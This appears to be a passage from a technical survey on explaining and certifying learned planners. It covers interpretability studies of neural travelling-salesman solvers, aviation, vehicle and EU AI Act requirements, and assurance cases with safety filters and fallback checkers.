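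Neither operators' reported trust in the system nor their number of correct decisions can show whether explanations help them catch bad plans. Suppose operators review 100 plans, of which 10 are bad. Without explanations, they accept 5 bad plans and reject 10 good ones. With explanations, they accept 8 bad plans and reject 2 good ones. Their total errors fall from 15 to 10, and their trust has probably risen, but they accept three more bad plans. A useful study would need to include bad plans deliberately, give explanations to only some operators, and report the two kinds of error separately.

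Kikuta and colleagues measured the accuracy and speed of their labels, Selvey and colleagues measured the length of their explanations and the time needed to compute them, and Aigner and colleagues measured the extra travel time. None of them tested whether users caught more bad plans. Their methods may well help, but an operator cannot learn from these results how much checking an explanation could save.

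### Can an explanation replace a guarantee?

The strongest argument for explanations is that they can reveal an error in the problem given to the optimiser. Suppose a fault has reduced generator A's limit to 60 MW this morning, but the planning data still list it as 80 MW. The plan A = 80, B = 20 then passes every check, and its certificate of optimality is correct for the stated problem, but neither can reveal the error because both rely on the wrong data. An operator who reads "A is at its limit of 80 MW" may remember the fault and stop the plan.

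Some explanations also prove that a plan works from a whole set of starting states. If a sequence explained by Selvey and colleagues' method reaches the goal, the same actions reach it from every starting state that matches the explanation. In the toll example, the plan works on any day of the week, as long as the other listed facts hold. This guarantee holds only if the rules describing the actions are right.

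But an abductive explanation proves only that the network would make the same decision in every state the explanation covers. "The robot turned right because the obstacle was on its right" could be minimal, faithful and formally proven, and the robot would still crash. To guarantee safety, an engineer would have to show separately that the action is safe in all of those states. A reason taken from the problem, by contrast, can justify one good plan even if the network that produced it fails on the next input.

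Time also limits what explanations can do. A person can study the reasons for a rover's drive before sending the commands, but can't do the same for 288 dispatches a day or a steering command every tenth of a second. In the faster systems, a program has to check every plan against the constraints, and people can read explanations for the few plans that someone has reason to question.

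## What has been found inside neural route solvers?

A program that explains a finished route by comparing it with alternatives would give the same explanation whichever network produced the route. To find out why a particular network chose that route, researchers have to study the numbers inside it. Since 2025, at least three groups have done this for networks that solve the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through a set of stops.

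### How three solvers choose the next stop

Most findings concern three networks: AM (the Attention Model, 2019), POMO (2020) and LEHD (2023). Each first converts the two coordinates of every stop into a list of 128 numbers, the stop's embedding. Attention layers then update each embedding with a weighted mix of the others, so it also reflects the surrounding stops. To extend the route, the network uses the embeddings of the current stop, the starting stop and the unvisited stops to score each unvisited stop, then moves to the one with the highest score.

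AM and POMO process the stops mostly in an encoder, which runs once before the route begins. A small decoder then uses the same embeddings to choose every stop. LEHD has a one-layer encoder and a six-layer decoder, which recalculates the embeddings of the remaining stops at every step. AM and POMO learned by trial and error, with shorter routes earning higher rewards, while LEHD learned from solved examples.

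### Reading the numbers and changing them

Linear probes and sparse autoencoders find correlations by reading the numbers inside a network without changing the network. A linear probe is a formula, w · h + b, that predicts some fact from an embedding h. Researchers fit w and b on some maps and test the formula on others. If it predicts well, the embedding contains the fact in a form that a weighted sum can extract. A sparse autoencoder searches for recurring patterns in the embeddings without being given a fact to look for.

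Other tools change the numbers inside the network while it is running. Ablation replaces some of them with zeros or averages. Activation patching replaces them with the numbers from another stop or map. Steering shifts them by a chosen amount in a chosen direction, such as the w of a probe. Everything else stays the same, so any change in the output must come from the intervention.

In the two-generator grid, the correct network and the one that always sets A to 80 MW output the same plan at a demand of 100 MW. Both calculate B = 20 along the way, so a probe would find the same value in both. If an engineer overwrites the 20 with 30, the correct network gives A the rest of the demand and outputs (70, 30), while the other outputs (80, 30). The intervention reveals the fixed rule without a test at any other demand.

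Interventions can also mislead. If they change the network's internal values to ones that never occur in normal use, the network may break in ways that don't reflect how it normally works.

### Distances and greedy choices

*Probing Neural Combinatorial Optimization Models* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a linear probe could predict the distance between the current stop and an unvisited one. The probe's R², the share of the variation in distance it accounts for, was zero before the first attention layer, because a distance is not a weighted sum of coordinates. After the last layer of LEHD, a neural route solver, R² was 0.94.

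The probe's score was only 0.25 for AM and 0.20 for POMO. The scores rose to 0.93 and 0.79 when the probe also received the products of the two stops' embeddings, which resemble what the decoder calculates. For POMO, these products already gave 0.71 before any attention layer, since squared distances contain products of coordinates: (x₁ − x₂)² = x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + x₂². POMO's six layers therefore added little to what the probe could recover.

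Another probe had to tell links on the shortest route from links on a greedy route, where the two routes differed. For each map, a solver found the shortest route, and a program built the greedy one by always going to the nearest stop. With products included, the probe ranked a randomly chosen link from the shortest route above a randomly chosen greedy link 83% to 86% of the time, compared with about 50% before the first attention layer.

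The networks compute their mostly good choices from these same embeddings, so the information had to be there. The order in which it appears is more informative. One attention layer is enough for distances, while the ability to tell good links from greedy ones mostly improves in deeper layers.

Zhang and colleagues then checked which of the 128 numbers the probes relied on most. In LEHD, these were numbers 31 and 97, so the researchers removed them and tested the effect on 100-stop routes.

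| Change to LEHD's final embeddings | Average gap |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57% |
| Keep only numbers 31 and 97 | 0.65% |
| Keep only numbers 7 and 78 | 384% |
| Set 31 and 97 to zero | 60% |
| Set 98 and 126 to zero | 0.62% |

This test is an intervention, so it proves that LEHD's choices depend on those two numbers. But LEHD computes the scores from the final embedding with a single weighted sum, so the test shows where the result is stored but little about how LEHD calculated it.

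Based on this finding, Zhang and colleagues added a small training penalty that encourages LEHD to use fewer numbers in its final embeddings. The gap fell from 3.17% to 2.87% on 1,000-stop maps and from 5.26% to 4.94% on a public library of routing problems. The strongest penalty they tried raised the gap on the library to 8.61%.

### Features that resemble geometry

A probe can only find facts that a researcher thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders are based on the idea, set out in the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), that a network's internal numbers are a sum of many "features", each a direction in the space of embeddings. There can be more features than numbers, so a single number may be part of several unrelated features.

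To separate the features mixed together in an embedding x, a sparse autoencoder converts x into a longer list of numbers, z = Wx + b. It keeps the k largest entries, sets the others to zero and is trained to reconstruct x from what remains. Because few entries are nonzero at once, each tends to respond to one recognisable feature.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers*, Narad, Boussioux and Wagner (2025) applied a sparse autoencoder to an AM-like network that produced close-to-optimal routes on 100-stop maps. They gave the autoencoder four times as many features as the embedding has dimensions, allowed a tenth of them to be active, and trained it on embeddings from 100,000 maps. They then overlaid ten maps and coloured each stop by how strongly a feature responded to it. Some features responded to stops on the outer boundary, some to dense clusters, and others to stops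 on one side of a dividing line.

A boundary feature would be useful because the shortest route on a flat map always visits the outermost stops in their order around the edge. But this work doesn't show whether the network uses the feature for that. Narad and colleagues call their analysis "primarily correlational" and leave patching to future work. They also identified the features by eye and chose the autoencoder's settings partly by how interpretable its features looked, which makes tidy results more likely.

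### Using a solver's embeddings for other questions

Embeddings can be useful even if nobody knows how the network uses them. In *Probing Neural TSP Representations for Prescriptive Decision Support*, Narad, Boussioux and Wagner (2026) trained probes to answer two questions a dispatcher might ask: which stop, if dropped, would shorten the route most, and which link, if lost to a road closure for example, would lengthen it most. The answers are a rough counterpart of shadow prices, and finding them exactly for a 100-stop map takes 101 runs of an exact solver.

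Combining the probes with simple geometric measures identified the best stop to drop on 65% of test maps, compared with 58% for the best existing shortcut. For the most critical link, the figures were 73% and 67%, but the test set for links had only 100 maps, so the improvement amounts to six maps.

A later version of the paper used real road travel times, with mixed results. On 100-stop problems, the probe ranked the best stop to drop in its top five 70% of the time, compared with 66% for a conventional shortcut, but the shortcut's first choice was right more often. On 500-stop problems, a probe that used the solver's embeddings scored 25%, compared with 34% for one that used only the raw travel data.

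These probes describe the map; they do not change the solver or explain its routes. Better solvers do not necessarily yield better probes. In a comparison of seven networks, LEHD had a much smaller optimality gap than AM, but the top five suggestions included the best stop to drop 40% of the time for LEHD and 60% for AM. Narad and colleagues attribute LEHD's low score to its small encoder.

### Sweeping around the map

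*Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (Askari, Teymourian and colleagues, 2026) examines how AM, POMO and LEHD build their routes. All three were trained on maps of 100 stops placed uniformly at random. The main comparison used 500-stop maps of seven kinds, including clustered ones, so it changed both the number of stops and their layout.

Askari and colleagues measured the angle from the starting stop to the current one as each route grew. On average, POMO moved clockwise around the start and AM anticlockwise. Both also moved back and forth between the edge of the map and its interior far more often than the other solvers. To measure this, the researchers sorted each map's stops into layers by removing the outermost stops, then the outermost of those left, and so on. They then counted how often a route went from the outer layers to the deep ones and back.

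A fixed sweep works reasonably well when stops are spread evenly. On a clustered map, the route can leave a cluster before visiting all its stops and come back later. The table shows the average gaps, including those of networks retrained on clustered maps.

| Solver | 100 stops, even | 100 stops, clustered | 500 stops, even | 500 stops, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM | 4.35% | 41.40% | 20.95% | 51.78% |
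| POMO | 0.85% | 7.00% | 34.01% | 43.54% |
| POMO, retrained | 3.18% | 2.61% | 24.56% | 24.71% |
| LEHD | 0.57% | 1.49% | 1.62% | 5.41% |
| LEHD, retrained | 0.85% | 0.45% | 1.36% | 1.91% |

Each network produced a single route per map. POMO normally builds several routes, using different starting stops and rotated copies of the map, and keeps the shortest. Its users would therefore see smaller gaps than these. AM's results on clustered maps also depend heavily on the map's orientation. With 100 stops, its gap differed by an average of 80 percentage points between the best and worst of six rotations, compared with 2.4 points for LEHD.

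The retrained POMO still moved clockwise, but it now made its inward and outward movements inside one cluster before going on to the next. At 500 stops, its gap fell on all seven kinds of map. This supports the explanation that the sweep causes the long routes, but does not prove it. The gap also fell on evenly spread maps, which have no clusters to jump between, so retraining may have changed other things. Retraining also made both POMO and LEHD worse on evenly spread maps with 100 stops, the kind they were originally trained on.

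Askari and colleagues attribute the rigid pattern to the small decoder, which has to choose every stop from fixed embeddings. This is plausible, but LEHD differs from AM and POMO in both architecture and training method, so comparing them cannot show which difference is responsible. The sweep is also visible in the routes, so people can see it without looking inside the network.

### Does LEHD plan ahead?

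Askari and colleagues looked inside LEHD by training probes to predict which stop the network would visit one step later, two steps later and so on. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the stop LEHD later chose, even if that choice was poor. The table gives the probes' accuracy on 100-stop maps for the fifth of LEHD's six decoder layers. The last column covers only decisions in which LEHD did not go to the nearest stop.

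| Steps ahead | All decisions | Next stop is not the nearest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.6% | 83.4% |
| 2 | 86.0% | 68.4% |
| 3 | 58.1% | 39.4% |
| 4 | 32.9% | 30.1% |
| 5 | 22.4% | 19.7% |

With 50 stops left, a random guess would be right 2% of the time. For AM and POMO, accuracy dropped sharply after the first step. LEHD's embeddings therefore contain information about the next few stops that a nearest-stop rule does not explain. This is a correlation, so steering was needed to test whether LEHD uses the information.

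Suppose LEHD is about to send a van to the bakery, and its second choice is the school. The researchers forced the school as the next stop and recorded where LEHD would go afterwards, say to the library and then the museum. They went back to the original decision and altered only the embeddings of those later stops, two to five steps ahead, leaving the bakery and the school alone. Each embedding r became:

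r + α × w / ‖w‖²

Here w is the direction of the probe for that number of steps. Because w · w = ‖w‖², the change raises the probe's score by exactly α. In effect, it strengthens the signal that the van will reach the library in two steps.

The school's score then rose relative to the bakery's. Random changes of the same size had little effect, as did changes to stops much later in the route. The altered embeddings also stayed similar to the originals (a cosine similarity of 0.97, where 1 means the same direction), so the result is probably not just due to a broken network. But the experiment measured a shift in scores, which does not show how often the van would have gone to the school.

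A second experiment moved the later stops on the school branch. Moving them closer together shifted LEHD's preference towards the school, while POMO's changed much less. Moving them further apart made no meaningful difference to LEHD. This is odd if LEHD compares the lengths of the two branches, because a longer branch should make the school less attractive.

Askari and colleagues compare this short look-ahead to model predictive control. Their patching experiment suggests that LEHD's choices also depend on where the route must end. They replaced the starting stop's embedding with that of a stop the route had already visited, then scored how similar the order of the remaining stops was before and after, where 1 means the same order.

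When the substitute was in nearly the same direction from the current stop as the real start, LEHD's score was 0.77. When it was in nearly the opposite direction, the score fell to 0.39, and the new order was a better match for the reverse of the old one, at 0.54. LEHD had often reversed the rest of the route so that it finished near the substitute. POMO's score stayed at about 0.96 whatever the direction, so the change largely did not affect its route.

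Askari and colleagues overstate when they describe earlier studies of route solvers as exclusively correlational, since Zhang and colleagues had already set parts of LEHD's embeddings to zero. But Askari's experiments go further than Zhang's, because they connect particular information, such as the position of the start, to particular choices.

### What can an engineer do with this?

A delivery firm whose customers live in separate towns has a reason not to use a version of AM or POMO trained on maps with evenly spread customers. Ordinary tests on clustered maps would have revealed the same problem, but the explanation also gives a reason to expect trouble on untested clustered maps and suggests how to improve the training data.

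It can also suggest new tests. If LEHD's embeddings contain little information about stops more than five steps ahead, LEHD may do badly when an early choice matters only much later. For example, a van might have to turn left at the first junction to reach its tenth customer before a delivery deadline. This is a guess, because Askari and colleagues did not study deadlines, but an engineer could test it by building maps with such deadlines.

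These findings are averages over sampled maps, so they do not limit how bad a single route can be. Even a perfect description of POMO's clockwise sweep would not give a maximum gap from the optimal route. A firm that needs one would still have to compare each route with a dual bound or have a classical solver check it.

### Vans with limited capacity, games and power grids

Some of the patterns carry over to vans that can hold only a limited load and must return to a depot. LEHD's next few stops can again be read from its embeddings, and steering those embeddings again shifts its preferences. Patching the depot, however, often sends the van to different customers instead of reversing its route, and AM's sweep changes from anticlockwise to mildly clockwise. An engineer therefore can't assume that a pattern found on one routing problem will hold on another. The failures can also be much worse.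 With 1,000 evenly spread customers, the average gap was 4% for LEHD, 64% for AM and 302% for POMO.

Zhang and colleagues also probed a network that schedules jobs on machines and found that its embeddings contain information about which tasks must come first. For networks that play games, there is also evidence that the encoded information affects their choices. According to Askari and colleagues, Jenner and colleagues found in 2024 that the chess network Leela encodes good moves several turns ahead, and that in some positions its choice depends on them. In a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, Taufeeque and colleagues could read the network's moves roughly 50 steps in advance, and altering that information changed what the network did. The five-step horizon in LEHD is therefore not a general limit of neural networks.

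Of the experiments described so far, the one by Manalu and colleagues is the closest comparison for learned motion planners, but they changed the driving models' written reasons rather than the numbers inside the network.

A power-grid proxy would need different probes because it outputs all the generators' power levels at once, leaving no later steps to predict. An engineer could train a probe to predict from the proxy's activations which generators and lines are at their limits, using a solver to supply the correct answers. Patching those activations would then show whether the proxy's output depends on the limits or only on demand patterns that usually accompany them.

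## What must be shown before a learned planner is approved for use?

Regulators want evidence that the whole system is safe, so even a complete account of how a network chooses its plans would not be enough to get it approved for use in an aircraft. Most of their rules also assume that people wrote the software. Developers normally trace each requirement to the code that meets it, then test until every part of the code has run. A network's weights don't correspond to particular requirements, and every input uses all of its neurons to some degree. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who all work for aerospace manufacturers that want approval for such networks, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can therefore reach 100% coverage.

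### Aviation: frozen networks in less critical roles

Aviation authorities give software a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its current guidance on machine learning in March 2024. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, an applicant has to:

- show that the training and test data suit the conditions in which the system will operate;
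- give a numerical bound on how well the network's performance carries over to new inputs;
- test the network with noisy inputs and in abnormal situations;
- show that converting the network for the aircraft's computer has not made it worse;
- explain its outputs well enough for engineers to investigate faults and for pilots to use its advice.

The bound may be the hardest to supply, because deriving it theoretically from training data can require millions of samples. Applicants typically combine theory with extensive testing. The demand for explanations is more flexible, because EASA expects additional safety measures instead if nobody can fully understand the network's internal logic.

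EASA will initially accept only networks below level B that were trained offline by supervised learning. This could include a network that imitates a solver, but not one that learned to fly by trial and error.

A draft joint standard from two industry bodies has similar limits. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes it as covering only supervised learning, only networks that stop learning before use, and nothing above level C. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists a target of 31 December 2026. A separate report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

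EASA's rules are also unfinished. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would apply them to individual areas of aviation in 2026. In June 2026 EASA released a draft of its next guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and operations with no person present (EASA, 2026). Comments on the draft closed on 12 August.

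The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual applications before it writes general rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about the joint standard's emphasis on the development process, because a developer could follow a good process and still produce a bad network. The FAA wants evidence about the finished network, including its expected error, the statistical confidence in its outputs and how much those outputs change when an input changes slightly. Tests on fresh data can provide evidence about the expected error and statistical confidence, and neural network verification can bound the change in outputs.

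### Road vehicles: a documented safety argument

UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 are especially relevant to learned planners for cars. UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for evaluating autonomous products. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and supplements the industry's older safety standards. Both call for an assurance case rather than a single test that every planner must pass. An assurance case is the developer's structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

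A developer who follows both may still need legal approval, and the requirements vary by country. The European Union requires approval of a vehicle type before sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, so a learned planner can be used on the road before a regulator has examined it.

### Electricity grids: duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in the supply of electricity. Three of its articles are particularly relevant to a neural optimiser:

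- Article 13 requires instructions that help the operator interpret the system's output and understand its accuracy and limits.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, override its output and stop it.
- Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, and mentions backup plans as one way to achieve robustness.

None of them sets a maximum optimality gap or failure rate. A hybrid solver that checks each dispatch and hands poor ones to a conventional solver would be useful evidence under Article 15. Human oversight is harder to arrange for a system that produces 288 dispatches a day, since a person approving them all can hardly check each one. In a paper on aviation for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) similarly warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

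A dispatch network may also fall outside these duties. The Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, describe safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function, such as water-pressure monitors. A network that sets the output of every power station doesn't easily fit that description. The European Commission has drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. An operator should consult them before assuming that the duties do or don't apply.

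The duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, and the National Law Review reports that it moved the start date for critical infrastructure from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI covered by EU product legislation, AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* gives a start date of 2 August 2028. The Act's requirements reach aircraft differently, through aviation law, and EASA's proposed specifications are meant to apply them.

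The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, but AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* expressly excludes the critical infrastructure systems listed in point 2 of Annex III. A factory owner who loses power after an AI-assisted dispatch therefore can't use this article to demand an explanation from the grid operator. Where the right applies, the explanation must cover the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, but not the computation inside the network.

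### An assurance case for a vehicle in a loading yard

An assurance case consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects them. Suppose a delivery vehicle drives around a loading yard at up to 10 metres per second. A network proposes the vehicle's commands, and a safety filter applies the brakes whenever the vehicle would otherwise become unable to stop before the nearest obstacle. The main claim, that the vehicle will not injure anyone or damage anything in the yard, depends on six smaller claims.

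| | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Being able to stop before every obstacle is enough for safety in this yard | Analysis of possible accidents, review by yard staff |
| 2 | In the model, the filter always keeps the vehicle able to stop | Proof about the barrier function |
| 3 | The sensors detect every obstacle and measure distance to within 0.5 metres and speed to within 0.2 metres per second | Sensor tests, with a statistical bound on the failure rate |
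| 4 | The brakes start to work within 0.1 seconds and slow the vehicle by at least 3.5 metres per second each second | Brake tests on wet ground, maintenance records |
| 5 | The installed program computes what the proof assumed | Tests on the vehicle's own computer, version records |
| 6 | The vehicle stays within the conditions covered by the other claims | Monitoring of speed, slope and weather |

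The filter can overrule the network, so none of these claims concerns the network. Without a filter, claim 2 would need a proof about the network and the vehicle together, such as a proof that the vehicle's reachable set stays clear of obstacles. Verifying single commands would not be enough, as the near-collisions of the ACAS Xu networks showed. An optimality certificate would support a different claim, that the vehicle does its work with reasonable efficiency. Explanations of the vehicle's plans can help with claim 1, because a worker who reads them may notice a danger that the rules leave out.

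Paul, Prince and colleagues use a related argument in an FAA report on a system that helps an aircraft align with a runway. Their approach, called Overarching Properties, requires a developer to argue that the specified behaviour is the right one, that the system behaves that way, and that anything else in the system does no unacceptable harm. The last is particularly hard to show for a neural network. Engineers can search ordinary software for code that isn't needed to meet any requirement, but they can't usually identify which of a network's weights serve no purpose.

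### How the case can fail when the proof is correct

Claims 2, 3 and 4 can all be true and still not add up to a safe vehicle. Suppose the proof assumes perfect sensors and brakes that slow the vehicle by 4 metres per second each second. At 10 metres per second, it then needs 12.5 metres to stop, so the filter does nothing until an obstacle is that close. But the table allows for weaker brakes, a delay and measurement errors. If the speed sensor reads 10 when the true speed is 10.2, the vehicle may need:

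10.2² / (2 × 3.5) + 10.2 × 0.1 + 0.5 ≈ 16.4 metres

The three terms are the braking distance, the distance covered before the brakes start to work, and the error in the measured distance. An obstacle 12.5 metres away is much too close. The engineer can fix this by proving claim 2 again with the worst values from claims 3 and 4, but the vehicle will then brake earlier and work more slowly.

A larger margin helps only with errors of limited size. If the camera misses a pallet altogether, the filter measures the distance to whatever lies behind it. If the sensors miss one obstacle in 1,000, the case cannot support a lower failure rate than that, even with a perfect proof of claim 2.

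The specification can also be wrong. The stopping rule doesn't cover what is behind the vehicle, so a sudden stop that satisfies it could cause a forklift to hit the vehicle from behind. Someone who has worked in the yard might notice this problem, but a proof about the rule would not reveal it.

Every proof also covers only certain conditions. A proof for speeds up to 10 metres per second on level ground does not apply to a vehicle that reaches 11 on a ramp. A monitor can easily check speed and slope, but checking whether a camera image resembles those in the sensor tests is much harder, because nobody can list every kind of image the tests covered.

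Claim 5 can fail because computers round numbers. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Different processors may add the terms in a network's layers in different orders, so the same weights can produce slightly different outputs. These differences are usually tiny, but they can change a decision when two options have almost equal scores. This is one reason EASA wants evidence about the conversion from the training computer to the aircraft. Any later change to the aircraft's hardware or software platform also requires an analysis of which evidence is still valid.

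Retraining has a larger effect, because proofs and test results for the old weights no longer apply. In the loading yard, the filter's proof would still hold, because it does not depend on the network. For planners without such a filter, developers currently avoid the problem by freezing the network before approval. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) quotes Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi company Joby Aviation, who hopes for periodic updates without full recertification but says regulators and industry still have to define how this would work.

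### Is an independent checker enough?

In the loading yard, one shortcut to approval could be to certify the filter and the brakes and leave the learned planner uncertified. Aerospace engineers call this a simplex architecture, in which a monitor switches from a complex controller to a simple, trusted one when something goes wrong. Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, found a similar arrangement in road vehicles, where developers often limit learned methods to higher-level decisions, such as when to change lanes, and use conventional methods below them as a safeguard.

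A checker can greatly reduce what developers have to show about the planner. Suppose a fallback controller fails once in 10,000 uses. The aircraft then meets aviation's target of one serious failure per billion flight hours if the planner needs the fallback at most once in 100,000 hours. About 300,000 hours without needing the fallback would support that rate with 95% confidence, compared with 3 billion hours for a planner without a fallback. Supporting the fallback's own failure rate with the same confidence would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

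The planner's reliability still matters, because if it needed the same fallback once an hour, the aircraft would have a serious failure every 10,000 hours on average. The calculation assumes that the fallback is no more likely to fail when the planner has failed, which is doubtful if both depend on the same camera. A fallback must also exist, and while a vehicle in a yard can stop almost anywhere, an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land. In a machine learning project completed in 2020, the aerospace research group AVSI included among its questions to investigate the conditions under which a simplex architecture cannot work.

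Under current aviation guidance, a checker is not sufficient by itself. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not allow a network's assurance level to be reduced simply because the network is part of a larger system. In its 2026 paper, EASA says that tools used by approved organisations, such as software for planning maintenance, may not need approval if their outputs are "fully and independently verified", but this passage does not cover systems that fly the aircraft. EASA is still exploring whether monitors can count as evidence of compliance for learned functions on board.

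A checker is most convincing when it can test the whole claim. For a dispatch plan, simple arithmetic can confirm that supply meets demand, and there is usually time to call a solver if the plan fails. For a collision-avoidance planner, the checker has to predict what will happen next, so it needs its own evidence about sensors, motion and other traffic. I expect regulators to accept the first kind of design well before the second, but neither kind has a published approval route that depends on the checker alone.

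### What regulators have accepted so far

The clearest precedent is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends the best cruising altitude to pilots. The company replaced the function's computationally intensive solver with a compact neural network. A wrong recommendation would waste fuel but pose little danger, because the pilot decides whether to follow it. The function is therefore at level D, near the bottom of the scale.

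Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its intended operating conditions, an account of the training data and process, and test results for its accuracy and reliability. The two then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in a formal document called an issue paper. The network still had to meet the usual requirements for level D.

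In the panel discussion that Evans describes, Kyle Ford of Collins said the work with the FAA took over a year and was meant to test the route to certification. The function offered pilots nothing new. Collins employees contributed to both published accounts, Ford as a panellist and Cofer as co-author of the paper with Bezzecchi and Fabre. An agreed method of compliance is only a step towards approving a product and doesn't show that airlines use it. The case shows that a regulator will consider test evidence for a low-risk neural optimiser, but it offers little guidance for a planner whose mistakes could cause a crash.

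Bezzecchi and colleagues expected Europe's first formal approvals of machine learning by the end of 2025. EASA's September 2026 summary of its work mentions guidance, proposals and research but no approval, although the summary may not be complete. Inside Unmanned Systems' *EASA Discusses Autonomous Operations in New Artificial Intelligence Paper* describes one research project with Boeing on an experimental system that plans a taxi route from the controller's instructions and then steers the aircraft along it. Joby's autonomy software uses machine learning only for navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. Durand says everything else, which would include planning the flight path, relies on classical methods.

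Learned systems have been used in experiments under much lighter requirements. In 2022 and 2023, networks trained by reinforcement learning flew the X-62A, a modified US Air Force F-16, with safety pilots on board who could take control. Engineers reviewed and corrected the language model's route before Perseverance drove it on Mars. Both demonstrations relied on people who could intervene, so neither provides the evidence needed to approve a planner for use without human oversight.
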